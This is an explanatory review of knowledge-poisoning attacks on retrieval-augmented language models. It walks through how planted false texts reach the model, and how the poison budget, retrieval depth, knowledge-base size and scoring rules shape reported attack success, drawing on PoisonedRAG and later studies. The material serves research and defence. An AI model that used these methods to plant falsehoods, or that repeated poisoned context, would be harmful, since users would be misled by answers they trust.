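# How the number of poisoned facts affects attacks on the knowledge that language models draw on, and where more poison stops helping

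## How a language model answers from a knowledge base, and how an attack on it is measured

Knowledge poisoning is an attack on AI systems that look things up before they answer. A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from text that ends at some date, has gaps in its knowledge, and sometimes makes things up. Many services therefore give the model a store of documents. Software searches the store for each question and passes the best matches to the model along with the question. Anyone who can add a document to the store can add a false one, and the model may then repeat it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists documents, files, graphs of facts and the saved memories of AI systems as places where false material can sit, and notes that a planted item can keep affecting answers across queries.

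In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues found that adding just five false texts per question to a store of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The measured effect of one text, or of fifty, depends partly on how the system retrieves documents and partly on how the experimenter defines a unit of poison and a successful attack.

### Retrieval-augmented generation step by step

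This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It consists of a knowledge base (the store of texts), a retriever (the search software) and an LLM. Bing, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity are well-known examples.

Suppose a town called Tarrow runs a small chatbot that draws on four texts. Before anyone asks a question, a program called an encoder converts each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. When a resident asks when the footbridge opened, the encoder converts the question into the vector (0.9, 0.4). The retriever then scores each text by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the products. The text about the opening has the vector (0.8, 0.5), so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92.

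| Text in the knowledge base | Vector | Score against the question |
|---|---|---|
| The footbridge opened in 1931 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.92 |
| Repairs to the footbridge after a flood | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.75 |
| Market days in Tarrow | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.42 |
| A recipe for plum jam | (0.0, 0.1) | 0.04 |

The system passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model. The operator sets k, which is called the retrieval depth. With k = 2, the model receives the question, the text about the opening, the text about the repairs, and an instruction to answer from those texts. It replies that the bridge opened in 1931.

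Now suppose someone adds a text that dates the opening to 1950, with the vector (0.9, 0.5). It scores 1.01 and comes first. The text about the repairs drops out, leaving the model with one text for 1950 and one for 1931. A second false text, at (0.9, 0.4), scores 0.97 and pushes the true text into third place, so the model doesn't receive it. A third false text could only replace another false one. The scores measure only how closely each text resembles the question, not whether it is true.

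Plain RAG searches once per question, but some newer systems can search repeatedly. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) compared plain RAG with other systems, including an agent that can reword its query and search again any number of times. For such an agent, k limits how much text each search returns, but not the total that reaches the model.

### Who can write to a knowledge base

Zou and colleagues suggest that texts like the second and third in Tarrow could come from people who edit Wikipedia, people who publish fake news or run malicious websites, and insiders with access to a company's private documents. They cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Korn adds shared document repositories and upstream data suppliers as possible sources. Researchers usually assume that the attacker can insert texts but do little else.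 *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of the field, treats an attacker who can neither read nor delete what is already in the store as the realistic case, and gives Wikipedia and LinkedIn as public sites through which such an attacker could add material.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) observes that a retrieval library such as FAISS, a common tool for searching vectors, does not track who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding system has to control write access. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that conventional RAG systems often draw on a fixed, curated collection with limited write access. Most attack experiments assume the attacker has this access and measure what follows. *ToxicRAG* (2026) states that it does not consider whether any given deployment would grant it.

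On the open web, attackers hardly need special access, because anyone can publish. In September 2026, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* described campaigns that plant false customer-service numbers where search engines and chatbots will find them. Security researchers had detected active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reported on researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools picked it up within a week, but most of the other topics the researchers tried failed.

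Cases like these show that outsiders can get false material in front of a model. Measuring how the effect grows with the number of planted texts requires a knowledge base of known size, a known number of those texts, and questions with known answers.

### The attack and its two conditions

That set-up comes from Zou and colleagues, and most later work has kept it. The attacker picks M target questions and, for each, a target answer, which is a wrong answer that the attacker wants the system to give. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the target answer is Tim Cook. The attacker then adds N poisoned texts per question to the knowledge base, but cannot read the knowledge base or query the model. In the "white-box" version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the operator uses a publicly available retriever. In the harder "black-box" version,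 the attacker knows nothing about the retriever.

Write D for the clean knowledge base and Γ for the M × N poisoned texts. For question Qᵢ with target answer Rᵢ, let E(Qᵢ) be the k texts that the retriever fetches from D and Γ together. The attacker tries to choose Γ so as to maximise

(1/M) × Σᵢ I[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ)) = Rᵢ ]

where I equals 1 if the model's answer is the target answer and 0 if it is anything else. The expression is just the fraction of target questions on which the attacker gets the desired answer, and its usual name is the attack success rate (ASR).

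From this, Zou and colleagues derive two conditions on a poisoned text. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the k texts that the retriever fetches. The generation condition is that the model should give the target answer when that text is its only context. In their comparison of attacks, texts that met only one condition rarely produced the target answer. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, texts that matched the question but asserted nothing false filled every available place in the context, but the model gave the target answer only 3% of the time. When texts were optimised to steer the model without regard to retrieval, none were retrieved, and the model gave the target answer 2% of the time.

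Plain false statements, with nothing added to help retrieval, took 48% of the places among the retrieved texts on Natural Questions and succeeded on 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents, they took 99% of the places and succeeded on every question. An on-topic falsehood may therefore be retrieved without any special effort, depending on what else the knowledge base contains on the subject.

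A text must meet the retrieval condition to have any influence. The generation condition is better understood as a rule of thumb, because a text that fails to produce the target answer alone could still do so in combination with a genuine one. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, looked for such cases by planting texts meant to lead to the target answer only together with real evidence already in the knowledge base. Of 311 attempts, 27 produced the target answer, and only 7 of those required both the planted text and the real evidence. Such exceptions seem to be rare, at least with the small model (Llama-3-8B) that produced these seven.

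### Four ways to count the same poison

The poison budget, N, is the number of poisoned texts per target question. Other measures are the total number of poisoned texts, which is M × N for M target questions; the poisoning rate, which is that total as a share of the whole knowledge base; and the context share, which is the fraction of the k retrieved texts that are poisoned. Papers differ in which measures and symbols they use. Dahal and Xiong, for example, write p for N.

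An attack that adds five poisoned texts for each of 100 questions to the Natural Questions base puts 500 poisoned texts among about 2.68 million, a poisoning rate of about 0.02%. If the retriever fetches five texts per question and the poisoned ones score highest, the same attack has a context share of 100%, because every text the model receives is poisoned. The table shows other combinations of these quantities for the same base.

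| Target questions (M) | Budget (N) | Depth (k) | Poisoned texts in total | Poisoning rate | Highest possible context share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0002% | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 500 | 0.019% | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.037% | 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 500 | 0.019% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.004% | 10% |

Across the first three rows, the poisoning rate rises two-hundredfold, but the maximum amount of poison the model can read stays the same. The second and fourth rows have the same poisoning rate but differ tenfold in context share. In the original experiment, Zou and colleagues tested their 100 questions in ten trials of 10. If each trial started from a clean knowledge base, the base would have held only 50 poisoned texts at a time, or about 0.002% rather than 0.02%.

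The poisoning rate is a poor guide because most texts in a knowledge base are irrelevant to the targeted question. If Tarrow added a thousand more jam recipes to its four texts, the rate would fall sharply, but the top two results for the footbridge would not change. The attacker's texts have to outrank only the few genuine texts on the same subject. Zou and colleagues also ran their attack on a Wikipedia base of 21,015,324 texts, nearly eight times as large, with the same five texts per question. Success on the Natural Questions targets was 95%, against 97% on the smaller base. Size may matter more when the base is very small. Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, mentions a reproduction in which success fell as the base grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. A base that small may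 start with hardly any genuine texts on the target subject, so that growth adds some that can outrank the poisoned ones.

Counting poisoned texts per targeted question works because a text written for one question is seldom retrieved for another. When Zou and colleagues asked the poisoned system 1,000 questions the attack did not target, the retriever fetched a poisoned text for 0.3% of them in the black-box setting, and none of the answers changed.

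If r of the N poisoned texts are among the k texts the model receives, the context share is r/k (which retrieval researchers call precision), and the fraction of poisoned texts that reach the model is r/N (recall). Since r cannot exceed N or k, a budget of ten at a depth of five wastes at least half the texts. *TriShieldRAG* suggests that a lower threshold may matter too, because poison is already the majority of the context when more than k/2 poisoned texts are retrieved. Korn objects to the popular choice of N = 5 and k = 5 because it lets the attacker's texts dominate the context. A test with those settings shows whether a model will follow poisoned material but little about whether it can weigh a false text against true ones, so Korn plants one text and retrieves ten.

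### Which answers count as successes

A system can respond to a target question with the correct answer, the attacker's target answer or another wrong answer, or it can decline to answer. Dahal and Xiong give an example of another wrong answer. Asked which festival in the Indian state of Jharkhand honours cattle, a model said Govatsa Dwadashi, when the correct answer was Sohrai and the attacker's target was Pongal. ASR excludes that answer, but a measure of disruption, meaning loss of the correct answer whatever replaces it, includes it. If every response falls into exactly one of the four classes, disruption equals ASR plus the rates of other wrong answers and refusals, so it is never lower than ASR. Some studies treat disruption as the attacker's whole aim. For example, *RAG Safety* (2025), on attacks against graphs of facts, counts an attack as successful when the correct answer is missing.

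In practice the classes overlap, because most experimenters detect the target answer by searching the output for a string. Zou and colleagues did this and also checked the results by hand. The two methods gave similar success rates for one model (97% by string, 98% by hand) but differed more for GPT-4 (97% and 92%). *InceptionRAG* (2026) also searches for paraphrases of the target. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) searches for the correct answer and the target answer separately, so one output can count as both. None of these searches distinguishes an answer that asserts 1950 from one that mentions a source for 1950 and rejects it.

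To measure how much the scoring method matters, Dahal and Xiong scored the same answers twice, once by string search and once by asking a second LLM whether each answer endorsed the target. They used 100 answers per benchmark, all produced without a defense.

| Benchmark and scoring rule | 1 poisoned text | 5 poisoned texts | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, target string present | 60 | 96 | 36 |
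| HotpotQA, target endorsed | 35 | 77 | 42 |
| Natural Questions, target string present | 64 | 92 | 28 |
| Natural Questions, target endorsed | 42 | 59 | 17 |

The stricter rule lowers every figure. It also changes the gain from four more texts, which looks larger under endorsement than under string search on HotpotQA, and smaller on Natural Questions. The difference on Natural Questions may not hold, because the judging model marked 11 of those answers as uncertain at one text and 25 at five. If all of those were endorsements, the rise would be 31, slightly more than by string search. Even with no poison, 17 of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the target string, against 2 for Natural Questions, so part of the 60 is not due to the attack.

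The choice of questions also affects the reported success rates. Zou and colleagues average over all their target questions, though the clean system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions ones correctly. Korn bases the headline rates on questions that the system answers correctly without poison. The level of one curve is therefore a poor guide to the level of the other. The comparison is weaker still because the models in *PoisonedRAG*, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

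Refusals make ASR hardest to interpret, because they lower it just as correct answers do. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) counted refusals, correct answers and target answers separately across 432 configurations of a RAG system. One of their two models refused 8 percentage points less often than the other and gave the target answer 17 points more often. In He's experiments with defences, several configurations lowered ASR to the required level by refusing 69 to 80% of the poisoned queries. On an ASR curve alone, such a system looks the same as one that has learned to spot false texts.

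The loosest measure is how often poison is present in what the model receives, whatever the model then answers. Pereira and colleagues found that raising the retrieval depth from 2 to 5 increased this rate by 9 points but had a smaller effect on ASR. That effect was not among the five largest on ASR, the smallest of which was about 4 points.

He's main experiment tested a system that answers questions about British building regulations. It split 150 questions into two halves of 75 and planted one, three or five texts for each question in a half. Its strict version of ASR counts an attack as successful only if the answer omits the correct value, contains the attacker's value and is not a refusal. Each cell below gives the result for the first half, then the second.

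| Poisoned texts per question | Planted texts among the answer's cited sources | Correct value lost | Strict ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 40% / 34% | 16% / 11% |
| 3 | 99% / 99.7% | 49% / 46% | 17% / 15% |
| 5 | 99.6% / 99.5% | 60% / 62% | 22% / 27% |

Measured by presence, the attack succeeded completely with one poisoned text, and the other four added nothing. The loss of the correct value grew with every addition, although poisoning did not cause all of it, since the clean system already failed to answer 10 to 16% of the questions correctly. Strict ASR started much lower and also rose, faster between three and five texts than between one and three, with no plateau visible up to five. The retriever found the poisoned text every time, even when there was only one, but the poisoned share of the cited sources grew from about 22% with one text to 42% with five.

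## Retrieval saturation: how many poisoned texts reach the model

Retrieval saturation is the point after which adding poisoned texts no longer increases the number that the model reads. If every poisoned text scores higher than every genuine one, that number is min(N, k), the smaller of the budget N and the retrieval depth k. Each poisoned text up to the k-th displaces a genuine one. Any further poisoned text can only displace another poisoned one, as a third false text about the Tarrow footbridge would have done, so saturation in this simple case comes at N = k.

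### Precision, recall and F1 as the budget grows

Precision is the share of the k retrieved texts that are poisoned, and recall is the share of the N poisoned texts that the retriever fetches. The two change differently as N grows. Many papers combine them in the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If r poisoned texts reach the model, F1 simplifies to 2r/(N + k). The table gives all three measures for k = 5, assuming that the poisoned texts always rank first.

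| Budget (N) | Poisoned texts the model reads | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

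Precision measures how much of what the model reads is poisoned, and it stops rising at N = 5. Recall falls beyond that point because the extra poisoned texts aren't retrieved. F1 peaks at N = k and drops to 0.67 at N = 10, but this drop doesn't mean that the attack has weakened, because the model still reads five poisoned texts, as it does at N = 5.

In practice, poisoned texts don't always rank first. If the genuine text about the footbridge had scored 1.10, it would have ranked above the false texts at 1.01 and 0.97, leaving only one of the k = 2 places for poison. When some questions have a genuine text that strong, average exposure levels off below k.

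Saturation can also come later than N = k. Zou and colleagues' plain false statements took 48% of the places on Natural Questions but only 36% on MS-MARCO, a benchmark built from web searches. At those rates, an attacker would need about 10 texts on Natural Questions and 14 on MS-MARCO to fill five places, and probably more, since hardly any would be retrieved for some questions.

### The budget sweep in PoisonedRAG

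Zou and colleagues held k at five and varied N to test the effect of the budget. The success rate on Natural Questions rose until N reached five and then stayed level. Recall stayed high up to N = 5 and then fell, while F1 rose and then fell, as in the table above.

The plateau in the success rate is weak evidence of saturation by itself, because the attack already succeeded on 97% of the questions with five texts. Even if a sixth and seventh text had reached the model, they could have added at most three points. Precision is better evidence, because it also stopped rising once N passed five. For an attacker with no knowledge of the retriever, precision at N = 5 was 96% on Natural Questions (4.8 of the five places), 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS-MARCO. The MS-MARCO figure leaves about half a place for further texts to take.

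The same experimenters also held N at five and varied k. When k was five or less, nearly all the texts the model read were poisoned and the success rate was high. When k was above five, the retriever had to fill the remaining k − 5 places with genuine texts, and the success rate fell even though almost all the poisoned texts still reached the model. With k = 50, the five poisoned texts made up about a tenth of the context, and the attack succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Raising N above five at that k increased the success rate again. The finding that five poisoned texts are enough therefore applies to systems that retrieve about five texts.

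### A rule base with three places

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, measured exposure in a much smaller system. An LLM directs simulated drones, ground vehicles and a robot that guard a set of gates. For each command from a human operator, the retriever fetches the three most similar rules from a base of 60 and passes them to the LLM. The attacker knows which encoder produces the vectors and writes rules that resemble the whole range of likely commands. The researchers added between one and 20 of these rules and tried 20 commands at each level.

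One poisoned rule, or 1.6% of the enlarged base, reached the model for 17 of the 20 commands (85%). Five poisoned rules, or 7.7%, filled an average of 2.65 of the three retrieval places, and the average stayed the same up to 20 poisoned rules, or 25%. An average of 2.65 equals 53 of the 60 places across all 20 commands, so genuine rules still filled the other seven.

This may be because a rule written to suit every command can match a particular command less closely than a genuine rule on that subject. For a command about an unknown vehicle approaching the west gate, two genuine rules scored 0.852 and 0.839, and the poisoned rule came third with 0.831. For "Secure all the gates", the poisoned rule came first with 0.844, ahead of a genuine rule at 0.832. If that explanation is right, adding more poisoned rules of the same general kind would not displace the genuine ones.

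Like any poisoning rate, the 7.7% figure depends on the size of the knowledge base, so it is not a general threshold. The count of five poisoned texts for three retrieval slots might carry over to another system.

Solanki and colleagues count a mission as a failure whenever a poisoned rule is among the three that the model receives, whatever the model then decides. Their 85% failure rate therefore measures how often poison reaches the model, and they infer corrupted decisions from it without measuring them. The two rates can differ greatly. In He's experiment on building regulations, the retriever always found a single planted text, but few answers gave the attacker's value.

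### Whether a larger knowledge base needs more poison

Adding texts to the knowledge base hinders an attacker only if some of them, unlike the jam recipes in Tarrow, outrank the poison. If one genuine text in a million scores higher than a certain poisoned text, then about three rank ahead of it in a base of 2.7 million, and it reaches the model at k = 5. In a base of 21 million, about 21 rank ahead of it, and it doesn't reach the model. Adding ten more poisoned texts with the same score wouldn't help, because the same 21 genuine texts would outrank them too. A poisoned text that no genuine text outscores ranks first in both bases.

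The texts in *PoisonedRAG* seem to be mostly of the second kind. In Zou and colleagues' test on 21 million Wikipedia texts, the poisoned share of the retrieved texts was 95% for the Natural Questions targets, compared with 96% on the original 2.7 million. For the HotpotQA targets, whose original base has 5.2 million texts, it stayed at 100%. For the MS-MARCO targets it rose from 89% to 95%, although the new base was more than twice the size of the old one, so the kind of genuine text in the base mattered more here than the amount. The old base consists of web passages that Microsoft's Bing search engine found, and these probably match such questions more closely than Wikipedia does.

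In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) found a clearer effect of knowledge base size. The attack plants one document per question, written fluently so that neither a software filter nor a human reader will easily notice it. Qian built knowledge bases of increasing size from Wikipedia passages and recorded how often the planted document ranked in the top ten. A second LLM judged whether the answer endorsed the attacker's claim.

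| Passages in the base | Planted document in the top ten | Target answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 500,000 | 83.6% | 56.2% |
| 1 million | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The hit rate fell by 12 points as the base grew 210-fold, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. The figures from 5 million upwards come from a sample of 1,500 questions and have a margin of error of about 2 to 2.5 points, so the overall decline is more reliable than any single step. Size was again only part of the explanation, since the hit rate on MS-MARCO's own 8.8 million passages was 81.3%, higher than on the 5-million-passage base for Natural Questions.

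The success rate fell faster than the hit rate, by 18 points. Qian suggests that genuine texts in the context weaken the effect of the planted text even when it is retrieved. A simpler cause may also be that the hit rate covers the top ten texts, while the model in the standard set-up received only the top five. With 361,000 passages in the collection, the planted text was in the top ten for 84.6% of questions but in the top five for only 76.8%. If a larger collection pushes more planted texts from the top five into the next five, the success rate will fall without any change in the hit rate.

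The number of planted texts probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies, one of which used five per question and the other one. When Qian planted three documents per question instead of one, the hit rate at 361,000 passages rose from 84.6% to 94.3%, and success rose from 57.5% to 69.2%. If each document had missed the top ten independently, all three would have missed it on only 0.4% of questions, for a hit rate of 99.6%. The misses therefore cluster on certain questions, presumably those where many genuine texts match closely.

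But the number of texts can't account for the whole gap. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, 96% of the poisoned texts reached the top five. One such text without the other four should reach the top ten at least that often. When Qian rebuilt their attack with one text per question, the text reached the top ten only 78.6% of the time, even though the knowledge base was about a seventh of the size. The cause must lie in the rebuilt texts or in the questions, of which Qian used 3,452 and the original study 100. Requiring fluent texts also lowered the hit rate of Qian's own attack. A stricter fluency limit cut it from 84.6% to 76.3%, and a looser one raised it to 87.9%. Texts that match the question less closely are more easily outranked as the knowledge base grows.

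*ToxicRAG* tests another attack that uses one document per question, on smaller knowledge bases. Each base contained the genuine documents relevant to 100 HotpotQA questions, plus enough random ones to bring the total to between 1,000 and 100,000. In a single run, the attack's success varied less with size than that of CorruptRAG-AS, an earlier one-document attack. This doesn't conflict with the decline in Qian's results, because Qian's test starts at the size where this one ends. HotpotQA may also be an easy dataset to attack, since even plain false statements took 99% of the retrieved places there.

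The main experiments in *ToxicRAG* used even smaller knowledge bases, where counting poison per question is misleading. For Natural Questions, the base held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 poisoned ones, one for each target question. On average, 47% of the five retrieved texts were poisoned, or more than two per question. Each question had only one poisoned text of its own, so most of these came from attacks on other questions. Poison made up about 45% of the base, and a random draw of five texts would have included at least one poisoned text 95% of the time. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, an average of 0.7 poisoned texts were retrieved per question, and 66% of questions had any poison in the context, compared with 100% on Natural Questions.

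### Poison for one question and poison for all questions

An attacker who wants to reach every question faces a different problem, which researchers studied before they studied planted answers. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, sorted a large set of training questions into groups by the similarity of their vectors. For each group, they used the retriever's parameters to construct one passage whose vector lay close to those of all the group's questions. The passages were mostly unreadable strings of words. The researchers counted a success when at least one of these passages appeared among the top 20 results for a question not used in training. The table shows the results on Natural Questions for five retrievers from 2020 to 2022.

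| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR-mul | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

On Contriever, one passage is nearly enough for every question. On the other retrievers, success keeps rising well past 20 passages, the number of retrieval places, because each new passage serves a different group of questions and seldom competes with the rest. The attack is therefore limited by how many questions the passages cover. On DPR-nq, the marginal gain (the rise in success from one more passage) was about 0.4 points over the first 50 passages. With 500 passages, the attack reached at least half of the questions on every one of these retrievers. An attacker could instead use 500 texts to plant five for each of 100 target questions,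 and control almost everything the model reads on those questions.

The choice of retriever matters far more for general poison than for poison aimed at one question. On ANCE, a single general passage reached 1% of questions, while the question-specific texts of Zou and colleagues filled 96% of the places. Even with 50 passages, the general attack failed against BM25, an older method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), ten general passages succeeded on about 92% of Natural Questions with Contriever and 2% with DPR-nq. On ANCE, a better search for the wording raised success from 63% to 82% with the same number of passages.

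General passages like these meet the retrieval condition but not the generation condition. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, the passages filled 99% of the places but produced the target answer only 1% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues required each passage to open with a fixed false statement, the hit rate on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. Adding passages therefore raises the hit rate more when each one has to say something specific.

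Between these extremes, an attacker can target a subject. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested passages meant for any question about one concept, such as Harry Potter. Success rose as the number of passages increased from one to five to ten. With six of nine retrievers, ten passages in a base of 8.8 million were enough to appear in the top ten results for more than half of unseen questions, on average. Qian made one document serve several related questions, and the hit rate fell from 84.6% for one question to 76.3% for two and 58.4% for five. A document shared by five questions therefore reached nearly three of them on average, but was less reliable for any one.

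The battlefield rules also fall in this middle ground. A single poisoned rule could reach 85% of the commands because the commands all concerned similar tasks and only 60 genuine rules competed with it.

### Poison in one of several databases

Some systems search more than one database and merge the results. Pereira and colleagues included this arrangement in their 432 configurations, which they tested on 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. They compared one poisoned database, two databases with poison in one, and two databases with poison in both. The second database was a copy of the first, so it doubled the genuine texts without adding new information. They set the retrieval depth to two, three or five.

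Adding a clean copy lowered the attack success rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points and raised the rate of correct answers by 6.0 points. It also moved the poisoned text about 1.7 places down the ranking. Poisoning the second copy as well raised the success rate by 6.2 points, lowered the rate of correct answers by 6.6 points and moved the poison back up about 1.6 places. These averages cover three kinds of retriever and two LLMs, and the effects in a particular system could differ.

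Together, the two steps double both the poison and the genuine texts, but the success rate rises by only 1.8 points and the rate of correct answers falls by 0.6. The number of places stayed the same, and the clean copy helped because its texts competed with the poison for them.

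## The share of poison in what the model reads

Once the retriever has delivered as much poison as it can, an attack's success depends on how the model handles a mixture of false and genuine texts. Context share is the fraction of the retrieved texts that are poisoned. Zou and colleagues tested its effect by giving the model five texts, of which one to five were poisoned texts chosen at random and the rest were genuine. This varied the context share from 20% to 100%, regardless of how high the poisoned texts would have ranked in a real search.

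### From one poisoned text in five to five in five

The table shows the attack success rate in percent, with the gain from each added text in brackets. The white-box attacker, unlike the black-box attacker, has tuned the wording to the retriever.

| Questions and attacker | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, black-box | 48 | 76 (+28) | 84 (+8) | 90 (+6) | 100 (+10) |
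| Natural Questions, white-box | 40 | 67 (+27) | 83 (+16) | 92 (+9) | 97 (+5) |
| HotpotQA, black-box | 54 | 64 (+10) | 78 (+14) | 88 (+10) | 100 (+12) |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 51 | 75 (+24) | 91 (+16) | 93 (+2) | 94 (+1) |
| MS-MARCO, black-box | 44 | 65 (+21) | 84 (+19) | 93 (+9) | 99 (+6) |
| MS-MARCO, white-box | 35 | 56 (+21) | 75 (+19) | 87 (+12) | 93 (+6) |

The first poisoned text brought the largest gain in every row, between 35 and 54 points. In four of the six rows, each later text added less than the one before. In the black-box rows for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the fifth text added slightly more than the fourth. This may be because the fifth text replaces the last genuine one, leaving nothing in the context to contradict the attacker. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a genuine text defeated the attack. GPT-4 was asked who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" and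 given a planted text crediting John Newton and a genuine one crediting William Chatterton Dix. It answered Dix. But with about 100 questions per rate, the larger gain from the fifth text amounts to a few questions and could be chance.

When one in five of the texts the model read was poisoned, the attack succeeded far more than a fifth of the time. Some of those successes were easy, because the clean system already failed on 30% of the Natural Questions targets, 20% of the HotpotQA ones and 17% of the MS-MARCO ones. But even if the black-box text succeeded on all of these, it must also have succeeded on at least a quarter of the Natural Questions targets that the clean system answered correctly, over 40% of the HotpotQA ones and about a third of the MS-MARCO ones.

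White-box texts, which the attacker tunes using knowledge of the retriever, succeeded 3 to 9 points less often than black-box texts when the model read one poisoned text, and 3 to 6 points less often when it read five. Zou and colleagues suspect that the tuning slightly damages a text's meaning. Tuning helps a text get into the context, but this test gave both attackers the same number of places there.

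Each step along a row adds a poisoned text and removes a genuine one. Zou and colleagues' experiment varying the retrieval depth k helps to separate the effects of these two changes. When k was 1, the model usually read only one poisoned text, and the attack success rate was high. When the model read one poisoned text alongside four genuine ones, the attack worked about half the time or less. The amount of poison was the same in both cases, so the genuine texts must account for the difference.

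An average share can also mislead when the poison is unevenly spread across questions. In the main MS-MARCO experiment, the black-box texts took 89% of the places, or about 4.5 out of five. Based on the table, the success rate should have been about 96%, but it was 91%. Some questions probably drew five poisoned texts while others drew few. In the extreme case, where 89% of the questions drew only poisoned texts and the rest drew none, the success rate would have been about 88%.

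The same share of poison can affect systems differently. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on Self-RAG, whose model is trained to decide when to use retrieved texts and to criticise its own drafts, and on CRAG, which grades the retrieved texts for relevance. On HotpotQA, every retrieved text was still poisoned, but the black-box attack's success rate fell from 99% to 87% with Self-RAG and to 76% with CRAG.

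### Separate chances or a weighted share

The shrinking gains might mean that each poisoned text has its own separate chance of convincing the model. If one text succeeds with probability p, then m texts all fail with probability (1 − p)^m, and the attack succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

Later texts add less because the attack already succeeds on most questions with the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues do not propose this model, but the predictions below take p from their success rates with one poisoned text.

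Another simple model treats the answer as a contest between the two kinds of text. Give each poisoned text a weight of 1 and each genuine text a weight of a, and let the success rate equal the poisoned part of the total weight:

m / (m + a(k − m))

With k = 5, the one-text rates give a = 0.27 on Natural Questions and 0.21 on HotpotQA, so a genuine text would count for about a quarter as much as a poisoned one. Zou and colleagues did not propose this model either; it is a calculation from the published rates.

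| Poisoned texts (m) | Natural Questions, measured | Separate chances | Weighted share | HotpotQA, measured | Separate chances | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 73 | 71 | 64 | 79 | 76 |
| 3 | 84 | 86 | 85 | 78 | 90 | 88 |
| 4 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 88 | 96 | 95 |
| 5 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

Both models match the Natural Questions figures to within 5 points, which is about the sampling error of a single rate. The separate-chances model also stays within 5 points throughout the two MS-MARCO rows and the two white-box rows not shown here. On black-box HotpotQA, it overpredicts by 15 points at two texts, 12 at three and about 8 at four.

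Overprediction of this kind means that the second text tends to succeed on the same questions as the first. This would happen if some questions were much easier to attack than others. Suppose a single text succeeded 90% of the time on half the questions and 18% of the time on the other half. The average would still be 54%, but a second text would raise it only to 66%, close to the measured 64%. However, the same assumption gives 81% at five texts, where the measured rate was 100%. It should also apply to the white-box texts, but on HotpotQA those closely follow the model of separate chances. The black-box texts for a question may have resembled one another more, so that the second added little to the first. The gap at two texts could also be due to chance, since it is only about twice its standard error.

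Both models produce nearly the same curve at k = 5, so a good fit there is weak evidence for either. Their predictions differ when the system retrieves more genuine texts. Under the model of separate chances, genuine texts make no difference, so five poisoned texts among 50 should succeed on 98% of HotpotQA questions, as they would on their own. The weighted-share model's prediction falls to 34%. When Zou and colleagues ran this test, the attack succeeded on 41% of questions, so the model of separate chances fails here despite its good fit in the table.

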